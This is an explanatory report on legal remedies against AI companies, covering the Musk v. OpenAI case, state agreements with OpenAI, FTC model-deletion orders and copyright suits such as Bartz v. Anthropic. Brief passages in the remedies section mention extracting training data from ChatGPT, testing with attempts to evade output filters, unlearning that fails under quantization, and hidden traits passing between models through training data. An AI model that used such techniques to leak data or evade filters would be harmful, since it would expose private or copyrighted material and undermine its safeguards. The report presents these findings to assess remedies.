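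The law restricts these suits because charities would spend much of their money in court if every donor could sue to enforce their missions. A competitor could also use a past donation as grounds for a suit meant to harm the charity, and Musk owned a rival lab, xAI. But the restriction leaves the public dependent on one or two state officials, and nobody else can easily step in if they decide not to act.

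OpenAI was also right that the proposed supervision would have been very hard to carry out. A judge would have had to decide indefinitely whether each product release and financing served the mission. A judge spent twelve years overseeing the AT&T decree, and its restrictions were much more specific than a duty to benefit humanity.

### What the jury decided

After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust also failed. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding at once. She was hearing evidence on remedies when the jury returned its verdict, which ended the case before she ruled on any of them.

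Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Goldman reported that the judge called the date by which Musk should have sued a factual issue and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. Musk would have a hard time winning an appeal, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of that kind. Even if he won, the likely result would be another trial, held after the new structure had been in place for another year or more.

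The finding that Musk sued too late applies to the earlier events in which OpenAI built up its for-profit arm. It cannot apply to the recapitalization, which closed in October 2025, after he sued in 2024. Someone with standing, which in practice means the attorneys general, could still have brought a timely suit over that deal. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims about charitable trusts.

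### Analysis: what unwinding would have required

Unwinding OpenAI's restructuring would have been different from dividing AT&T or Microsoft, because the engineers, computers and products could have stayed where they were. ChatGPT's users might have noticed nothing on the day of the order. The difficulty would have been with people who hold rights in the new company.

Investors are the largest group. Courts usually protect someone who pays fair value for property without knowing that the seller held it in breach of trust. OpenAI's later investors could point out that two attorneys general had reviewed the deal without objecting. But Musk's suit was well known, and any careful investor would have read about it, so a judge might treat them as having knowingly taken a risk. That argument is weaker against someone who buys a few shares through a pension fund after a stock-market listing.

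Even a judge who rejected the investors' claim to protection would have to decide what to give them. Under the old structure they would hold capped interests, but an investor who bought ordinary shares in 2026 never agreed to a cap. The judge would have to invent a cap or order a refund. OpenAI would have spent much of the money on chips and data centers, so it could pay refunds only by raising new money, which would be very difficult while its ownership was unsettled.

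Employees hold shares as part of their pay, and some may have sold shares, paid tax on them or turned down other jobs because of them. A judge could convert unsold shares back into the kind of interest they replaced, but could not sensibly recover money from every employee who had sold. A lab depends more on its researchers than on any legal structure, and many employees would leave if the conversion sharply cut their pay.

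Microsoft was the only major investor among the defendants, so the judge could have given it direct orders. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider in the October 2025 agreement, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. But if a judge cancelled Microsoft's shares, Microsoft would want its exclusivity back, and OpenAI may since have signed conflicting contracts with other cloud providers.

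Those providers, along with lenders and landlords, agreed to deal with the new company. Large loans often become due early if control of the borrower changes. A judge could leave these contracts in place by keeping the company as a legal entity and changing only who controls it, but she could not stop a lender outside the case from demanding early repayment under its contract. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 19 also requires a court, where feasible, to bring in people whose interests its judgment would impair. Bringing in hundreds of shareholders could by itself take months.

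A complete return to the 2024 structure was therefore probably not feasible by the time of the trial. A partial reversal looks much more feasible. A judge could have ordered OpenAI to issue more shares to the nonprofit, which would dilute the other shareholders without cancelling anyone's shares. If this raised the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 40%, the others' combined stake would fall from 74% to 60%, and each would lose about a fifth of its percentage. The judge could also have required that most of the nonprofit's directors hold no position in the company, or that the mission come before profit in all decisions instead of only those about safety. These orders would change votes and future profits without requiring refunds.

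OpenAI argued that unwinding the restructuring would disrupt parties who had "ordered their affairs around the completed recapitalization". That was true, but OpenAI had closed the deal while the suit was pending, and each new investor strengthened the argument. If courts accept this argument without asking who knew about the suit, a lab that is sued has an incentive to raise money quickly.

### JELD-WEN: a merger partly undone after twelve years

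Courts have sometimes reversed transactions much older than OpenAI's. In October 2012, JELD-WEN, a large door manufacturer, bought its competitor CMI. The merger left two major US suppliers of doorskins, the molded panels that form the front and back of many interior doors. The Justice Department reviewed the merger and did not challenge it, but Steves and Sons, a smaller Texas company that bought doorskins to make its own doors, sued in 2016.

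A jury in Virginia found in 2018 that JELD-WEN's merger with CMI had violated antitrust law, and the judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell the doorskin plant in Towanda, Pennsylvania, that it had acquired in the merger. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* in 2021, although the companies had been combined for more than eight years. JELD-WEN completed the sale in January 2025, more than twelve years after the merger.

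The case answers two arguments a lab might make. A private company could still sue after the government decided not to object to the merger, and the merger's age did not protect it. Damages alone were not enough, because Steves needed a long-term supply of doorskins to stay in business and its main supplier was also its competitor.

But Steves had advantages that Musk lacked. Federal antitrust law expressly lets private parties seek injunctions, and the Supreme Court decided in 1990 that such injunctions can include forced sales. Steves sought relief for its own injury, so it did not need to sue on anyone else's behalf. It also sued less than four years after the merger closed, and the courts rejected JELD-WEN's argument that Steves had waited too long.

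Divesting the Towanda plant was also physically easier than undoing OpenAI's recapitalization would be. The plant was still a single site with an identifiable product, and it could be transferred to a new owner. JELD-WEN did not have to recreate CMI as it was in 2012. A recapitalization creates a new set of claims on the same business, so there is no plant to hand back. JELD-WEN would be a better guide if one frontier lab bought another, at least until the two had merged their research teams and trained a model together.

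### What the attorneys general obtained

While Musk's case awaited trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had begun reviewing the restructuring in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to assess it. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

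The two officials had leverage that Musk did not. OpenAI wanted their clearance before closing, and part of a SoftBank investment of up to $40 billion depended on the restructuring. California's authority was less certain because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit. In a letter to the California office that May, OpenAI (2025) deferred the dispute over the scope of that authority.

The main terms are these:

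- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
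- Within a year of the deal, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on its board.
- The company publishes a report on its mission every year.

California's version, the state Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), adds regular meetings with senior managers. OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and pay for the experts the state hires to review such a change. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so to stop a change, the attorney general would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within those 21 days.

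The California agreement is a contract that no judge approved or entered as an order, so breaking it is not contempt. The state would first have to sue, prove a breach and obtain an order. The parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Jennings secured Delaware's terms as conditions of her formal statement that she did not object, and she too would have to sue to enforce them. Users, employees and donors are not parties to either arrangement, and California's applies only to its signatories.

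Some of the terms are weaker than they look. The nonprofit's powers over the company depend on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can choose to give up. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. A September 2024 board resolution partly defines the safety committee's powers, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

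The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days, which suggests that the legal power to remove someone may have little effect if employees and investors refuse to accept it.

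### Whether agreement was the better route

The attorneys general achieved much more than Musk. They changed the plan before it took effect, when OpenAI could still revise it without harming anyone who had relied on it. They also had clear standing to act for the public. Musk's suit may have helped by drawing attention to the plan, but he won no order from the court.

The agreements are weaker at holding OpenAI to its promises. A judge reviewed the AT&T settlement and insisted on changes, but nobody had to defend the OpenAI terms in open court. Critics could not ask a judge why the profit caps had disappeared or what the nonprofit received in return, and the value of its warrant remained undisclosed. Enforcement will also depend on future attorneys general, who may be less interested in the subject or unwilling to confront a large employer. The California agreement repeatedly mentions OpenAI's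 jobs and tax revenue in the state.

The attorneys general could have acted early and still had the terms made into a court order by filing a suit and a proposed consent decree on the same day. OpenAI might have resisted, since violating a decree would have exposed it to contempt. A decree would also have taken longer, and a judge might have questioned parts of the bargain. But OpenAI needed to complete the restructuring, so the states were in a good position to ask for a decree.

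California kept some power to challenge the recapitalization, because its promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. The agreement also does not settle anyone's rights in other litigation. State officials have continued to investigate the company, and *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports a joint inquiry into user safety, data practices and child protection. If California found that OpenAI had misled it about the recapitalization, it would have the standing that Musk lacked. But undoing the recapitalization would by then disrupt more investors, employees and contracts than it would have when Musk tried.

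## Everalbum and other US orders to delete AI models

A judge could have reversed OpenAI's restructuring without shutting down ChatGPT, but an order to delete a trained model takes away the product and whatever customers have built on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, issued the first such order in 2019 and had obtained at least nine more by early 2025. One of the clearest examples is its settlement with Everalbum, a San Francisco company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos.

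### What Everalbum had to delete

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them and switched it on for everyone. Until April 2019, users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could not turn it off. The company also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to train its own face-recognition models, which it offered to business customers. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it would apply face recognition, and that it had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them.

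The settlement became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly agreed to them
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users

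Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who consented, but it had to delete models trained on users' photos regardless of consent, presumably because each model's weights combine information from everyone's photos.

After each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe what it kept and delete it within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended. The FTC could demand records and interview willing staff, but no outside expert had to inspect the company's computers. The order lasts at least 20 years, and because it came from the agency and not a court, a violation leads to civil penalties instead of contempt. Everalbum admitted no wrongdoing, and the order did not require it to pay anything.

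The law firm Perkins Coie noticed that the FTC's complaint described how Everalbum had trained its models but made no legal claim about the training. In a settlement, a company can agree to give up more than the claims against it would justify. A judge deciding a contested case would probably have wanted a closer link between the violation and the models before ordering their deletion.

Everalbum stayed in business after the order. It had closed the app in August 2020, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), and went on selling face recognition under the name Paravision. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* says the company reported that it had already deleted the data and algorithms. Outsiders can't easily check this because the public version of Paravision's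 compliance report is redacted.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The first order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. The app's users had been told it would not collect anything that identified them. The table compares that order with three issued after Everalbum's.

| Order | What the company had to delete | The business |
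|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | The Facebook data, and any algorithms or equations that originated from it | Already closed |
| WW, for its Kurbo app (2022) | Children's data collected without verified parental consent, and models developed with data from Kurbo's child users | The former Weight Watchers, with sales of about $1.2 billion a year; Kurbo was a small subsidiary |
| Ring (2023) | Customers' videos and face embeddings from before March 2018, and models developed by reviewing the videos | A maker of home cameras owned by Amazon |
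| Rite Aid (2024) | Photos and videos from its face-recognition system, and models derived from them | A pharmacy chain that had more than 2,000 stores when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023 |

Some of these companies were large, but there is little sign that the public depended on any of the deleted models. Cambridge Analytica no longer existed. WW's main business was weight loss for adults. Ring got an exception for any deletion that was "technically infeasible". A similar exception would be valuable to a lab whose models had been trained on the data years earlier.

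The FTC could have ordered the deletion of models that many more people used, but did not. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant and using them to train speech recognition. The order barred Amazon from building or improving models with recordings that it should have deleted, but did not require it to delete existing models. This might be because the FTC was concerned for Alexa's users, or because Amazon was in a strong bargaining position.

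Courts have rarely had to decide whether the FTC can demand deletion. The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, found that every FTC deletion order came from a settlement except the one against Cambridge Analytica, which did not contest the case. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, found no court ruling on when deletion is appropriate. Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy models trained on Texans' faces, but the 2024 settlement did not require this. Some copyright plaintiffs have also asked judges to order AI models destroyed.

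### AMG Capital and the FTC's limited access to money

Another reason for the FTC to seek deletion is that it often cannot get money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction, and for decades the agency also used that section to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorize orders to pay back past gains. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay about $1.27 billion. The FTC can still recover money in other ways, for example when a company breaks a specific rule such as the one on children's privacy, but these routes are narrower or slower. It also generally cannot fine a company for first violating the broad ban on deceptive practices. In a letter about the Everalbum settlement, the FTC urged Congress to allow fines for first violations involving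 privacy and data security.

Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is still available after *AMG* because it requires no payment and prevents future use of the model. That argument is strongest when the model would go on causing harm, but it is weaker when the FTC's aim is to take away a past benefit, which is how the agency's officials have usually explained the remedy. A company contesting an order could quote Rebecca Slaughter, who as the FTC's acting chair compared deletion to the disgorgement of "ill-gotten monetary gains".

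Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, suspects that FTC commissioners were developing deletion orders to replace the enforcement tools they were losing. But the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came before the Supreme Court decided *AMG* in April 2021, so the ruling may explain why the FTC ordered deletion more often, but not why it started.

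### What has changed since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first result came on December 22, when the FTC canceled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

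The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the tool had legitimate uses. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the original order as a commissioner.

Rytr never had to delete a model, so this doesn't prove that the FTC has abandoned deletion. The agency said it would still act against companies that use AI to deceive people. But the latest deletion orders Wilf-Townsend lists are from January 13, 2025, a week before the administration changed. If the agency now wants stronger evidence of harm before it restricts an AI product, it will probably ask for deletion less often.

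Milder orders also have the advantage of being reversible, as the Rytr case shows. Rytr was free to offer its review service again once the FTC canceled the ban, but canceling the Everalbum order would not bring back the deleted models. Because a successful appeal would not restore a deleted model either, a lab that appeals against a deletion order has a strong argument for a stay.

### Wrongly taken data and harmful use

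Lee argues that people use one name for two different remedies. A court may order a company to delete a model because it took the training data unlawfully, even if the model is harmless. This resembles disgorgement. A court may also order deletion because using the model hurts people, which resembles a product recall and can apply even if the company obtained all the data lawfully.

Lee's example of a model that might deserve a recall is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed. It marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's". Amazon scrapped the tool without being ordered to. Scrapping it made sense because it had one purpose and Amazon's engineers could not be sure that they had removed the bias.

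The Rite Aid order mixed the two ideas. The FTC accused the chain of using face recognition carelessly. In one case, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which addressed the problem. But the deletion clause covered models derived from customers' photos, and the faulty system may not have been one of them. Rite Aid had bought that system from two vendors and did not develop models itself, so Lee thinks the clause placed no burden on it. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the photos to delete them and any derived models, although those companies were not parties to the order.

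Lee finds deletion inappropriate in many cases, and her strongest reason is the harm to other businesses. One general-purpose model may run both a résumé screener that discriminates and an email tool that doesn't. Deleting the model would shut down both, while an injunction against using it in hiring would stop only the discrimination. Courts would also struggle to find out who depends on a model. Lee mentions the "scream test", in which software companies sometimes switch off a component briefly to see who complains, but a judge could hardly do that to a model that hospitals use.

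### The case for deletion and the problem of proportion

Law professor Tiffany Li made one of the main arguments for deleting models in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022). She argues that deleting the training data is not enough because the data leaves an "algorithmic shadow" in the model. The model may reveal some of the data or make guesses about people based on it. Li wants individuals to have a legal right to have such models deleted. She expects the threat of deletion to make companies more careful, though she accepts that it could hurt small companies and discourage innovation.

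Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this but objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model if any part of its training data was unlawful. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the data reportedly used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would still require OpenAI to delete GPT-4. A plaintiff with a tiny claim could use the threat of deletion to demand a settlement far larger than any harm.

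He wants judges to begin by roughly estimating how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, who would be hurt by deleting the model or by leaving it in place, and whether a milder order would work. This resembles the test in *eBay*, and a court that followed his approach would be unlikely to order a frontier lab to delete its main model over a small part of the data.

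Kaminski objects that deletion was attractive partly because nobody had to put a price on a loss of privacy, and that Wilf-Townsend's test brings valuation back. That is a real drawback, but a judge would often need only a rough estimate. It is fairly obvious that one novel contributes little to a general chatbot and that users' faces contributed a lot to Everalbum's models.

### Five ways to treat a large model

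A court has several options short of ordering a large model destroyed. The least expensive is an output filter, which blocks or rewrites certain answers before they reach the user but leaves the model's weights unchanged. An expert could test the filter by sending the system a fixed set of requests and counting the failures. The requests should include deliberate attempts to get around the filter. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT. A filter suits a case about a model that repeats private or copyrighted text, but it does much less when the complaint is that the company built the model with data it had no right to use.

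Unlike a filter, machine unlearning changes the model's weights. Lee considers it promising when only a small part of the data is unlawful, although the methods are immature. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. A court-appointed expert should therefore test compressed versions too.

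Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce the same weights. Even a good test of the finished model therefore would not prove that a company had removed the data's influence. A monitor would have to watch the company carry out the unlearning procedure, or examine reliable records of it.

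Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the unlawful data entered late, the lab can return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat the later training without it. This removes the data's direct influence, but the lab loses the later lawful training until it has repeated it. To check the lab's records, an expert could compare dated training logs with digital fingerprints of the saved files and rerun a short stretch of training. The method fails if the lab mixed the data in from the start, which is likely with text collected from the web. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposed training separate parts of a system on separate slices of data, so that only some parts need retraining. On one simple task, this made removal 4.6 times as fast as retraining the whole system, but on a harder task it was only about 1.4 times as fast. The lab must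 also plan for this before training begins.

Full retraining means training a new model from scratch without the unlawful data. It is the most reliable way to remove the data and still have a product, provided that the lab finds every copy. A monitor could search the new dataset for the plaintiff's material before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats from the training data of several fairly small models. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models treated after training, but they could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. Retraining is also expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

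Destroying a model without replacing it removes everything in the company's own copies, lawful and unlawful. The company usually confirms the destruction in a sworn statement, as in Everalbum, and a monitor could also inspect storage systems and backups. No technical test can rule out a copy on a disconnected drive. A hidden copy would be valuable, since anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying to train it.

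A judge can combine these choices. For example, the order could require the lab to install a filter within days, train a replacement over the following year, and destroy the old model once customers have moved. Some of the violation would continue for that year, but users would keep the service.

### Derived models and published weights

Deleting one model may leave models derived from it in use. Customers may have adapted it to their own work, and the lab may have used its outputs to train a smaller or newer model. Wilf-Townsend notes that a company that keeps an old model can use it to help train the next one.

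Which models an order covers then depends heavily on its wording. Everalbum had to delete models developed "using" its users' biometric information, and it is debatable whether that covers a later model trained only on an earlier model's output. Cambridge Analytica had to delete anything that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data, which more clearly includes such later models. But if a judge applied that wording to a frontier lab, it might cover every model the lab had released since the first one trained on the data, because labs often use one generation of models to help build the next.

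Inspecting the material passed from one model to another would not always reveal which traits were passed on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model. A court would therefore need records of which models the lab used to make its training data.

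Deletion is even harder to enforce when a model's weights have been published, because an order would probably not bind strangers who have already downloaded them. A judge can make the lab remove its official copy, stop issuing updates and notify known customers. Sites that host the weights may also remove them when they learn of the order. But businesses that use the official version are the most likely to comply, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep their copy.

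If a plaintiff has a strong claim against a model whose weights haven't been published, the judge could forbid the lab to publish them until the case is over. This would keep a later deletion order useful, and it would cost the lab far less than deletion because the lab could still sell access through its own servers.

### Comparing the cost of deletion with the harm

Suppose a lab unlawfully used private messages to train its main model and caused $10 million of harm. Retraining without the messages costs $500 million and takes six months. If the lab has to switch the old model off at once, it also loses six months of revenue, say $1.2 billion after subtracting what it saves by not serving customers. Deletion then costs the lab $1.7 billion, or 170 times the harm.

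Courts sometimes justify a penalty larger than the harm because many violations go undetected. If enforcers caught only one violation in ten, a court could justify a penalty of about $100 million on that basis, but deletion would still cost 17 times as much.

The lab's gain may be a better measure than the victims' loss. That gain depends on how much the messages contributed to the model. We can estimate it by assuming that the model is worth the $1.7 billion the lab would lose without it and that all the training data is equally useful.

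| Share of data wrongly taken | Gain from that data | Harm or gain, whichever is larger | Cost of deletion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.7 million | $10 million | 170 |
| 1% | $17 million | $17 million | 100 |
| 10% | $170 million | $170 million | 10 |
| 60% | $1.02 billion | $1.02 billion | 1.7 |

At 60%, deletion is roughly proportionate. It would cost the lab more if the lab couldn't build an equally good model from the remaining data, but that would also suggest that the lab owed more of its success to the violation. At 0.1%, deletion is very hard to justify unless the model continues to cause serious harm or the lab broke the law deliberately.

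The assumption that all data is equally useful will often be wrong. Lee gives the example of a legal assistant built on GPT-4 and adapted with more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny fraction of the training data but probably account for much of what lawyers pay for. If the company had taken them unlawfully, a judge who looked only at the amount of data would badly underestimate the company's gain.

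If the lab may keep the old model running while it trains the new one, the cost falls from $1.7 billion to $500 million. With 10% of the data wrongly taken, that is about three times the gain instead of ten. The judge could also make the lab pay for each month it keeps using the old model, to give it a reason to finish quickly.

These figures exclude customers' costs. If 2,000 businesses each spent $100,000 testing a replacement, they would spend $200 million, 20 times the original harm, and the victims would receive none of it. In a private suit, the lab could pay the victims to give up their right to deletion. Wilf-Townsend doubts that a public agency could properly make such a deal, because it would be selling permission to keep benefiting from a violation.

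## Copyright cases against AI developers: payment, deletion of files and injunctions

The FTC obtained its deletion orders almost entirely through settlements, over models that few people depended on. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued the makers of much more widely used models, and US copyright law expressly lets a judge order infringing items destroyed. In the largest result so far, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books and kept its Claude models in service.

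### Lawful training and an unlawful library

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup set out the facts in *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, mainly LibGen and PiLiMi. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept everything in a permanent library, and its engineers chose books from it for training.

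Fair use is a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Alsup applied it separately to each thing Anthropic had done. He ruled that training was fair use, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic discarded the paper copies and did not pass the scans on. Keeping the pirated copies was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought the books and planned to keep the copies "forever" whether or not it trained on them.

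This ruling largely determined which remedies the authors could expect. The models came from the use the ruling found lawful, so there was little basis for ordering their deletion. The violation involved files that no customer used, so Anthropic could destroy them without interrupting anyone's work.

Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. He still found the training to be fair use, because filters screened the models' answers before they reached the public and nobody had alleged that any answer infringed. He added that evidence of infringing answers would have made it "a different case".

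### How $900,000 became $72 billion

A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (Samuelson, 2024) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Either side can have a jury set the amount, and within that range the statute requires only that the award be "just".

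Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors, so on their own they could have won at most $900,000. On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class, which let them also sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The final list had 482,460 works.

| Award per work | 482,460 listed works | 7 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| About $3,109 (settlement) | $1.5 billion | $21.8 billion |
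| $30,000 (maximum if not willful) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |

Authors Alliance (2025), which opposed certification, used the seven million figure and quoted a law professor's phrase, "business-ending liability". Seven million was too high because statutory damages are awarded per work, not per copy, and Anthropic had five copies of one of Bartz's novels. The class also excluded books whose owners had not registered them in time. But in July 2025 nobody had a final list of the books, and even the smaller total was frightening. Alsup had written in June that Claude brought in more than $1 billion a year.

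### Why Anthropic settled without facing an injunction

The $1.5 billion settlement was about 2% of the maximum award for the listed works. If Anthropic thought it had a 2% chance of paying the maximum, the settlement was roughly a fair price, even ignoring the much greater chance of a smaller award. A jury might well have chosen an amount near the minimum, and courts have questioned whether enormous totals of statutory damages violate due process. But a company can't rely on a low jury award or a due process challenge when one bad outcome would destroy it.

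Under Rule 62, a defendant who wants to stop the plaintiff from collecting a judgment during an appeal normally has to provide a bond or other security. A young company that could not provide security for a judgment of tens of billions of dollars might have gone bankrupt before the appeals court heard its arguments.

The trial was due to start on December 1, 2025. Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to pause the case, saying that the Ninth Circuit usually took about three months to decide whether to review a class certification. It warned of "business-threatening" damages and said it might have to settle however strong its defense. The arithmetic supports this warning, though Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress the danger. The two sides agreed on settlement terms in August, while Anthropic's petition to the Ninth Circuit was still pending.

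Anthropic also argued that a delay would not hurt the authors, because they wanted only money. That was a sensible argument for a pause, but against a claim for money Anthropic could not use one of the main defenses to an injunction, which is that it would harm people who use the product. A jury setting statutory damages does not have to consider what would happen to a hospital that uses Claude if Anthropic failed, so widespread dependence on Claude would have given the company little protection.

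If a verdict had bankrupted the company, its customers might still have kept the service. A bankruptcy court would probably have looked for a buyer for the models, since they would be worth far more running than switched off. But customers would have faced months of uncertainty, and the authors might have recovered only part of the award.

### What Anthropic paid, and what it had to destroy

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), owners had claimed more than 91% of the listed works by April. She cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million, which left more for the owners.

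Anthropic is paying the settlement in four installments. *Status Report* (Class Counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic, 2026) put the first distribution at $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed works. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reported that both sides expected the first payments in the week of November 23. The last $450 million is due by September 2027, or earlier if Anthropic completes a qualifying funding round, and should add roughly $930 per work after fees, plus interest. Paying over two years is much easier for a growing company than paying a judgment all at once, and this was one of the main things Anthropic gained by settling.

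At $15 a copy, the listed books would have cost about $7 million to buy, and Anthropic paid roughly 200 times that. The payment should discourage labs from using pirate sites, though it does not discourage them from training on books they have bought.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says this must be done within 30 days after final judgment, with a written certification. Files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve are exempt, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. That exemption could last for years, because the same files may be evidence in other lawsuits.

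One class member asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to have the models deleted as well, but she replied that this went beyond the settlement. She also noted Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of the pirated collections, which would be consistent with that statement if those models were never released commercially. The statement does not cover Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books that Anthropic downloaded in 2021.

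The authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying. They can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic has done since August 25, 2025. If Claude reproduced long passages of an author's novel, the author could still ask for an order against the model itself.

### Whether a judge could order a model destroyed

Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows a court, as part of a final judgment, to order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the masters, molds and other articles used to reproduce them. The court can also impound such items while a case is pending.

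A law professor writing in The Conversation illustrates the rule with counterfeit vinyl records. A court can order the destruction of both the records and the master disk used to press them. A plaintiff could compare an AI model to the records if it has memorized an article, because the model itself may then be an infringing copy. A model that can be prompted to print the article may be more like the master disk.

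Samuelson points out that a training dataset and a model are separate. The dataset may contain exact copies of a newspaper's articles, while the model generally contains nothing recognizable, so a court could find that only the dataset infringes. Plaintiffs want courts to treat everything made from an infringing copy as tainted, but Samuelson says courts have so far been unwilling.

The master disk comparison is also weak because a pirated master disk has no lawful use, while a chatbot that occasionally repeats a news story also translates letters and corrects code. According to The Conversation, courts order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and is the only remedy that could stop the infringement. Under that standard, courts would almost never order the destruction of a general-purpose model, because the company could add a filter or train a replacement.

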